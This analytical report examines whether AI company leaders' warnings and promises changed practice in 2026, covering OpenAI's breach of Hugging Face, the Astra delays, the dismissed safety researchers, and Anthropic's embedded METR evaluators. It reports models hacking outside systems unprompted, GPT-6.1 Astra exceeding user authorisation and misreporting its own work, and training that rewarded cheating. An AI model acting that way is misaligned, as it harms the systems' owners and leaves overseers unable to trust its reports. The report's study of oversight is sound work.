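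The distinction also affects regulation. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames.

OpenAI's most important change since then is that, for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the evaluation continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. The new rule makes stopping the default, as it would be in a safety culture, but it still relies on people reacting in time. In the later training failure that David Robinson's essay described, somebody took two and a half hours to stop a run by hand. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut a model down automatically.

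### The delay of Astra

On 7 August 2026, less than three weeks after it discovered the break-in, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It had reached that conclusion the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on the model and told the White House it would delay the release.

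Eleven days later the company disclosed a two-week pause and said some of its largest planned training runs were still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* links the pause more closely to the incident and says the company used the two weeks to better isolate its training systems and expand its monitoring. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

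OpenAI stopped some of its work, and its Preparedness Framework had already committed it to pausing if a model reached the Critical level. This supports Kroll and colleagues' view that people can stop work more easily when their organisation has agreed beforehand which findings are decisive. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI lost by the delay, because it had not announced a release date for Astra and didn't answer Reuters' question about when the slowdown had begun (*OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

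GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test because OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. It was less lazy than GPT-6 Astra, but it sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of its own work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI cancelled the launch shortly before its annual developer conference and said it would work to make its next models safer.

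A failed safety test can therefore override a launch date at OpenAI. News of the cancellation came out a day before The New York Times reported on the executives who had put the schedule first, and both reports may well be accurate. Between the emails and the cancellation, the company had accidentally attacked another business and come under intense public scrutiny. The cancellation shows how OpenAI acts under that scrutiny, but not whether it will keep putting safety tests ahead of launch dates once the attention fades.

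### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. The dismissals became public within days of Robinson's resignation.

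OpenAI says the three fired employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo the company shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

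Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in posts on X and in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak says that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and that he received no details and nothing in writing. He also says that the company was still working out its policies during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.

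Balesni was discussing a shared commitment with other companies to keep models' written reasoning readable so people can monitor it. He says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets. He denies leaking any. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew of this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

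Wang's case, by contrast, concerns an executive's email. She had access to the inbox for recruiting work and says the IT department failed to remove her access when she later asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Neither OpenAI nor the researchers deny that Korbak and Balesni dealt closely with outsiders or that Wang opened the email. They disagree about whether this broke the rules and whether rule-breaking was the real reason. The researchers call the stated reasons a pretext, and the timing and lack of written explanations give that claim some support. But an employer might also take unauthorised access to an executive's messages seriously, whatever the employee thought about safety. In the statements that NPR quotes, OpenAI doesn't identify the information it says each person mishandled, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

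Korbak and colleagues also argue that the dismissals have made the remaining staff afraid to disagree. This could be true even if OpenAI acted in good faith. An employee who doesn't know which contact with METR got a colleague dismissed will tend to avoid METR altogether, so the evaluators will learn less about what to look for. The letter asks the company for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, which would reduce this fear whoever is right about the dismissals.

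There is little direct evidence that people have stopped speaking up. The claim comes from three people who have left the company and have their own reputations to defend, although they say they are worried about former colleagues. Employees could disagree openly before, and in July 394 OpenAI employees signed a public petition in favour of pacing. OpenAI could test the claim by comparing how many safety concerns its staff raised, and how often they consulted outside experts, before and after October.

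No public evidence connects the dismissals to a particular launch, but they matter to release decisions because a warning works only if someone dares to give it and someone with authority acts on it. The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring gave their warning, but nobody with authority acted on it. If Korbak and colleagues are right, employees will now give fewer warnings.

### Evidence from other companies

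In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Google made a similar disclosure, according to 杨. Several companies therefore had weak containment, but these disclosures don't show that deadlines caused it. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that Meta blamed an independent testing company for setting up a test wrongly and leaving a model with internet access. If that is right, outside testing can create its own risks, and companies that give testers more access also need to check how they use it.

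Anthropic says its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's own hacking incident is a reason to treat that assurance with caution. An Anthropic researcher resigned after the Hugging Face attack and gave dire warnings about where AI was heading. As NPR describes them, the warnings were about AI as a whole and don't show whether Anthropic's testers have enough time.

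The clearest evidence on testing time at Google DeepMind is still the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the UK AI Security Institute had no time to test before release. Google's internal testers may have had much more time. Outsiders can't tell how long anyone tested xAI's Grok 4 because its safety documents are missing.

Staff at all four companies have said little publicly about deadlines or ignored warnings. This may be because the companies' practice is better, their employees are more afraid to talk, or reporters have paid them less attention. OpenAI has had the largest number of alarming incidents, including more than ten in which its models tried to break into other organisations' systems without instructions, according to 杨. That alone would attract journalists. Kokotajlo, who has long criticised OpenAI's approach to safety, told The New York Times that poor security and careless training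 were partly the company's own failings, but that other AI companies were not much better.

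## Whether leaders' public promises change company practice

When a leader promises that a company will do something, people can later check whether it did. A warning about AI only describes a danger, so the company can't break it. The 2023 extinction statement contained no promises, so nobody could later accuse its signatories of failing to deliver. After Altman promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI, people could start asking when the evaluators would arrive and what they would see. Promises are easiest to check when they include an action, a date and somebody outside the company who can verify the result.

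### How a promise can reach practice

A public promise gives reporters and staff something to quote. Critics of the Gemini 2.5 Pro launch, for example, could cite Google's White House promise. Employees can also apply pressure, and their criticism does the most damage at a company that recruits people by promising to be careful. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several colleagues still at Anthropic supported the post, including Evan Hubinger, a safety lead, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

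Promises can also settle internal arguments about money. A manager who wants more computers for safety research has a stronger case if the chief executive has already announced the budget.

Companies can be legally liable for some public statements. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but a fine of that size would hardly affect Anthropic, which has raised $141 billion according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. Securities law is probably the greatest danger for a company selling shares to the public, because investors can sue over a materially misleading statement in the prospectus without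 proving that the company meant to mislead them.

Legal exposure encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to promise less. A lawyer would much prefer "we intend" to "we will". In his November 2026 essay, Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary measures as steps "which we hope to formalize over time".

A promise can take the place of action, because the company gets credit when it makes the announcement and bears the cost later, when fewer people are watching. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping a promise costs a company $30 million and getting caught breaking it costs $50 million. If outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of noticing, breaking the promise costs $10 million on average, so the company saves money by breaking it. Keeping the promise is the less expensive choice only if the chance of getting caught is above 60 per cent. A promise that nobody can check may also do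 harm if it persuades legislators that they don't need to act.

### How two promises from 2023 turned out

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine more companies joined later.

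Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and graded all sixteen companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

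A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public and the researchers could grade only what they could see. But outsiders can't rely on a promise that produces no evidence. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the White House promises. OpenAI, for example, was already testing its models before 2023. Companies also kept only some of the promises they made in Seoul to publish frontier safety policies.

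OpenAI made a more precise promise in the same month as the White House commitments. It set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged to give this work, over the next four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date. The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 total would be 2.5 per cent of the total three years later.

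About half a dozen people told Fortune in May 2024 that the team never got even that much, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

Unlike most promises, this pledge specified an amount and a deadline. However, it had no yearly schedule, and nobody outside OpenAI could see how the company divided its computing power. The team could have complained publicly in the first few months, but that would have embarrassed the executives who controlled its budget. Staff and reporters eventually held the company accountable for the pledge, but by then the team that was supposed to receive the computing power no longer existed.

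### The letter and the essay

Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked the US government to begin planning for a coordinated slowdown, because progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signers included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Shane Legg of Google DeepMind; and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. These leaders could have slowed some of the work themselves, but the letter did not commit their companies to anything.

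Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and this had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do, and he feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over computers across the whole internet. He asked every company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

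Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay contains a three-step plan, and only one step was a promise that Anthropic could keep alone. The company immediately committed to embedded evaluators, who would check that it followed its safety practices, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, which requires competitors to take part and governments to support them. The last step was for democratic governments to seek agreements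 with authoritarian ones, which Anthropic can only lobby for.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably on the day of the essay. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Musk posted "Dario is right" and repeated an old warning that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described this as a rare moment of agreement between competing laboratories but wrote that other forces were still pushing for speed.

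Leaders can easily express this kind of agreement without changing what their companies do. Musk's post didn't commit SpaceXAI to any change, and a company that is "considering" slowing down hasn't promised to do so. Altman's commitment to embedded evaluators was much more substantial. Some companies later made a related pledge to the government by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

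Anthropic filed a prospectus in October for its sale of shares. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will have embedded evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Amodei had named this same process as his first reason for slowing down. The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can want everyone to slow down and still plan to keep up if they don't. But someone who read only Amodei's essay would probably have expected more restraint from Anthropic than the prospectus described.

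### What Anthropic had done by the end of November

Anthropic began to keep its promise about evaluators within five weeks. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), six people from METR received company equipment, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team.

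The September promise, as Nolan reported it, was that evaluators could publish "without Anthropic's editorial control". Under the new arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk analysis, but it can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This falls a little short of the original wording but is much better than the terms METR had accepted shortly before. The table compares three reviews that METR started before the October announcement and published in the autumn.

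| Subject and date of publication | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment section of the August risk report, 20 October | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact it |
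| Speed of AI research at Anthropic, 5 November | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

METR (2026) explained the terms of the September review at the top of its summary. For the October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) noted in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had not used its right to redact and that METR had changed none of its conclusions. An unused veto can still influence a review, because the evaluators know while they write that the company could stop publication.

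In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the industry, and because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to turn down an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but METR lacks the legal backing that bank supervisors have.

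These objections are correct about METR's authority, since it can't stop a launch or fine anyone. But it can raise the chance that somebody notices a broken promise, which is valuable because staff, reporters and investors can then punish the company.

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment work, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months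 apart.

Anthropic did this without waiting for its rivals, which is more than Mowshowitz had expected from the October prospectus. But outsiders can't measure the delay to its training run, because nobody had announced when the run was supposed to start. They couldn't measure OpenAI's delay to Astra either. Protecting the weights also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, because a thief would get its most valuable product. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but he adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that at other times it doesn't.

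Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period of fourteen days between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

How much the two-week wait slows research depends on how much better the new model is. If the new model would let researchers work 10 per cent faster, the company loses about 1.4 days of work at the old pace by waiting. If it would double their speed, the company loses 14 days. The rule slows research only slightly when progress is gradual and much more when one model suddenly speeds up work on the next, which is the situation the rule is meant for. The wait also gives staff time to find problems before the model starts shaping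 its successor, though the Hugging Face models showed warning signs for six weeks before anybody understood them.

### OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's reply

Also on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) than give up human control.

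Pachocki suggested measuring the limit in perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model predicts the next word about as well as a guess among ten equally likely words, so a lower number means better predictions. Companies can calculate perplexity quickly and exactly.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could hold its models' perplexity steady while improving them through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding at practice tasks. The limit would then push research towards a method that already produced some of the worst behaviour of 2026, since OpenAI found that its training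 had sometimes rewarded cheating.

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations. California's SB 53 uses that number to define a frontier model, so the law may not cover some of the best models, even though legislators meant it to. Any fixed limit in a law or an agreement between companies has the same problem.

The exchange moved the discussion from whether to slow down to how to measure a slowdown. Kaplan showed a small but real openness towards a competitor by publishing the figures. Neither company had promised to stop at a particular number.

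| Promised or proposed | Done by early December 2026 | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR's team started in October | METR's published findings and its notes on redactions |
| Common limits on the pace of progress | OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed how to measure capability | Nothing yet, because no limit exists |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States and China had agreed on a hotline for AI incidents | Governments' statements, which don't depend on the companies |
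| Delay to Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, by Amodei's account | Very little without access to internal schedules |
| Fourteen-day wait before research use | Anthropic had adopted it as an experiment | Nothing directly, though an embedded evaluator could inspect usage records |

Anthropic announced its delay after the fact, so the delay was never a promise the company could have broken. Apart from the use of evaluators itself, every measure in the table that Anthropic took alone depends on the evaluators for verification.

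### METR's check on the August risk report

METR's work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what an outside check can achieve. The subject matters because Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to take further precautions if AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

In an earlier report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger survey and more "leading indicators", measurements that reveal a change early.

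Anthropic said in its next report, in August, that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code in its products. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) also reports that Anthropic publicly concluded that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic's trustees had not used their power to demand an outside review when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

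METR read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. The private version put Anthropic's central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version omitted that possibility. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

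Each statement in the public report was therefore defensible, but the report as a whole understated how fast research was speeding up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

METR published a fuller assessment the same day, 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no money from Anthropic but used free access to the company's models to analyse data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it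 had between March 2024 and October 2025.

That estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement was a factor of 1.9, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the main figure to 1.4. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Researchers can set up an experiment in an afternoon but still have to wait weeks for a training run.

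METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled and AI caused four-fifths of the increase, AI alone has raised it by a factor of about 1.8, slightly below the threshold. Small changes in either guess would put it above the threshold, which helps to explain why informed people disagreed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

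Anthropic's filings changed within days. In its first amended prospectus, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed a second amendment saying it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements can both be true because the system card covers a single model, while the amendment concerns where the company's research is heading.

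METR's findings probably influenced the filing, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Anthropic had already been moving towards the same conclusion, and it was about to sell shares, which gave its lawyers a strong reason to disclose anything important. The outside evaluation and the legal risk may have worked together, since a company would find it hard to tell investors that the threshold hadn't been reached when an evaluator with access to its data had just written that it might have been.

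The public still can't verify most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which is both a safety concern and a commercial one. Brinsa adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

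METR began this work on 12 August, a month before Amodei promised embedded evaluators, so the promise can't have led to this work, which is the best example of an outside check at Anthropic. Amodei may have been promising publicly to extend an arrangement that was already working. That would still be useful, because Anthropic could no longer end the arrangement without attracting attention.

### Leaders who warn and leaders who reassure

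If leaders' words changed practice, companies whose leaders warn about AI might do better on safety than those whose leaders reassure. A rough comparison using the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index gives mixed results. Anthropic's first place fits this idea. But xAI received a failing grade, even though Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, and it finished three places below Meta, whose chief executive prefers to reassure people.

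A leader's warnings about risk are clearly not enough to earn a company a good grade. They might still help when combined with something else, such as specific promises, but the index can't show whether they do, because it partly rewards disclosure and a leader who makes public promises is likely to disclose more. Anthropic's warnings and its high grade could also have the same cause, since its founders were worried about AI before they started the company.

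Five companies are too few for a useful statistical comparison. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI warn about AI's risks, while Meta's leader reassures the public. Even if Meta had ranked last of the five on safety practice, there would be a one-in-five probability of that happening by chance. The leaders are also hard to classify. Zuckerberg opposes new regulation, but Meta's chief AI scientist signed the letter calling for a slowdown.

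Researchers would learn more by following each company over time than by comparing companies' ranks, because a company's founders and history stay the same while its leaders' statements change. The autumn of 2026 is a poor period for such a study. Anthropic gave METR better terms during the same three months as the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, the White House Accord and a sale of shares, any of which could have been the cause. If companies whose leaders never called for a slowdown admit evaluators on similar terms, government pressure is a more likely cause than anything Amodei wrote.

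## Whether risk warnings are sincere, marketing or a bid for favourable rules

The leaders who warn about AI have mostly kept building it quickly, and many critics conclude that the warnings serve the companies' interests. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects three versions of this charge as "clearly false": that warnings advertise how powerful a product is, that they distract people from harm AI already does, and that they help the leading companies obtain rules that keep out competitors.

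The accusations that risk warnings are marketing or a bid for favourable rules each combine a claim about a warning's effect with a claim about the leader's motive. A leader who sincerely fears a disaster may also sell more shares by talking about it, and a warning may be correct even if the leader who gives it is cynical.

### Warnings as advertising

The advertising charge has three premises:

1. Customers and investors pay more for a more powerful model.
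2. A company that calls its model dangerous makes it sound powerful.
3. Leaders give warnings for this reason.

Critics who see risk warnings as marketing can point to Claude Mythos Preview. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card on 7 April 2026 for a model it did not plan to release publicly. In the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026), a security specialist dismissed the company's warnings as hype that would help it corner the market. Nine weeks after withholding Mythos, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge called the episode involving Anthropic and the US government "kayfable", a pun on "kayfabe", the wrestling term for presenting staged events as real.

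Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see a longer-term strategy in Anthropic's dealings with the US military. They argue that by working with the military early but limiting how it could use the models, Anthropic gained a reputation for responsibility that strengthens its market position.

Danger probably helps to sell some products. A security team wants the model that is best at finding flaws in its software. But a bank choosing a customer-service agent may well avoid one whose maker says it could get out of control. Few other industries have tried to sell their products by calling them dangerous, and nuclear power companies have always played down the risk of an accident. Anthropic's warning about hacking had some substance, since the US government restricted Fable within days of its release because of what it could do. A true warning can still be good publicity, so neither its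 truth nor the publicity it brings shows why the company gave it.

### Distraction from present harms

One view is that leaders talk about a possible future disaster to delay rules that would cost AI companies money straight away. Legislators can deal with only a few subjects at a time, so if they focus on extinction, they have less attention for rules on discrimination, deepfakes and surveillance.

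*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, gives the most developed version of the argument that risk warnings are an industry strategy. It begins in December 1953, when American tobacco executives met and decided to call for more research instead of directly contesting the evidence against smoking. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a new approach, which is to talk about much greater harm in the future instead of casting doubt on the harm their products do today.

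Kayser-Bril's evidence is a sequence of events in Europe. When the European Commission listed the risks of AI in 2021, it did not mention the collapse of society. In March 2023, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed the call observed one. By September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, moments later, praised the companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this together and thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked.

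The order of events is consistent with the charge, but also with other explanations. ChatGPT's release between 2021 and 2023 gave officials their own reasons to think about more powerful systems. The final AI Act also contains rules for general-purpose models that the Commission's 2021 draft lacked, so if the warnings affected the law, they may have added to the companies' duties as well as removing some.

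Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint to the Associated Press in September 2026. "Once again we're talking about existential risk," she said, arguing that this neglects present dangers such as military systems that already help to kill people. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), the agency's report on ABC News, adds data centres, mass surveillance and uncontrolled hacking to the list of neglected subjects. Hacking wasn't neglected, because Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The point about military use is stronger, since the calls for pacing that autumn had much less to do with it.

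Many experts see concern about present risks as compatible with concern about future ones. In the three-round Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists rated 24 risks. They expected the five most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. That list includes both the executives' concerns and their critics'. An experiment by Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about present harms. Legislators could still be easier to distract than the public, because they have to choose which bill to debate next.

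### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules serve the companies they govern, for instance by keeping out rivals. Alexander considers this the most popular of the three charges. Its premises are:

1. Safety rules are easier for a large company to afford than for a small one.
2. Governments that fear AI are more likely to adopt such rules, and to ask the leading companies what the rules should be.
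3. The leading companies spread fear in order to get them.

The first premise is plausible because fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a law requires tests that cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it on the tests, while a company with $100 million spends 20 per cent. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers.

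Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. The company asks governments to require everyone to do the kind of testing it already does, so its rivals would have to change more than it would. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, describes a similar advantage in finance that would need no new law. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), he says the big companies are "creating a wall or a moat" and predicts that they will present themselves as the safest choice for investors and chipmakers, which would leave smaller competitors short of money and computing power.

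Karpf also expects companies to capture the people who evaluate them. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff they work beside, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs there eventually. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from funders with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf compares these evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. METR refuses to take money from Anthropic, which addresses the funding problem but doesn't remove the incentive for evaluators to seek jobs there.

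The companies' record on proposed laws gives the charge only mixed support. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, points out that Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 proposal for binding safety rules. A company that wanted expensive regulation as a barrier to newcomers should have welcomed the bill. In October 2026, The Next Web reported safety advocates' complaints that the AI bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress was too weak. This suggests that the companies may prefer mild rules for themselves to harsh ones for everybody. Mild rules can also be a form of regulatory capture, but a leader who wanted them would have little reason to frighten people.

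### Researchers without a company to promote

Alexander's first reply to all three charges is that AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. His main evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Alexander reports that over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and that 72 per cent wanted safety research to get higher priority.

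This was the fourth edition of a survey that the research group AI Impacts began in 2016, according to the group's *FAQ*. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in the previous edition, in 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on how the question was worded. For one version, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high answers. Alexander's "over half" is therefore close to the top of the 2023 range. A cautious reading is that about half of AI researchers see a risk of one in ten or more, and that many of the others put it much lower.

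Worried people may also be more willing to answer questions about the end of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which audience members surveyed before a Harvard event on the subject put the risk at 50.5 per cent on average, about three times the researchers' figure. The paper attributes much of the gap to the audience having chosen to attend, though the wording and date of the question also differed. AI Impacts invites authors from major conferences whatever their views, which should make its sample much more representative. It believes critics underrate its methods.

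A survey of all researchers together shows that concern is common among people who have no product to advertise. Without separate figures for each group, though, it can't show that independent experts are "just as" worried as company staff. In a more recent survey, covered by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

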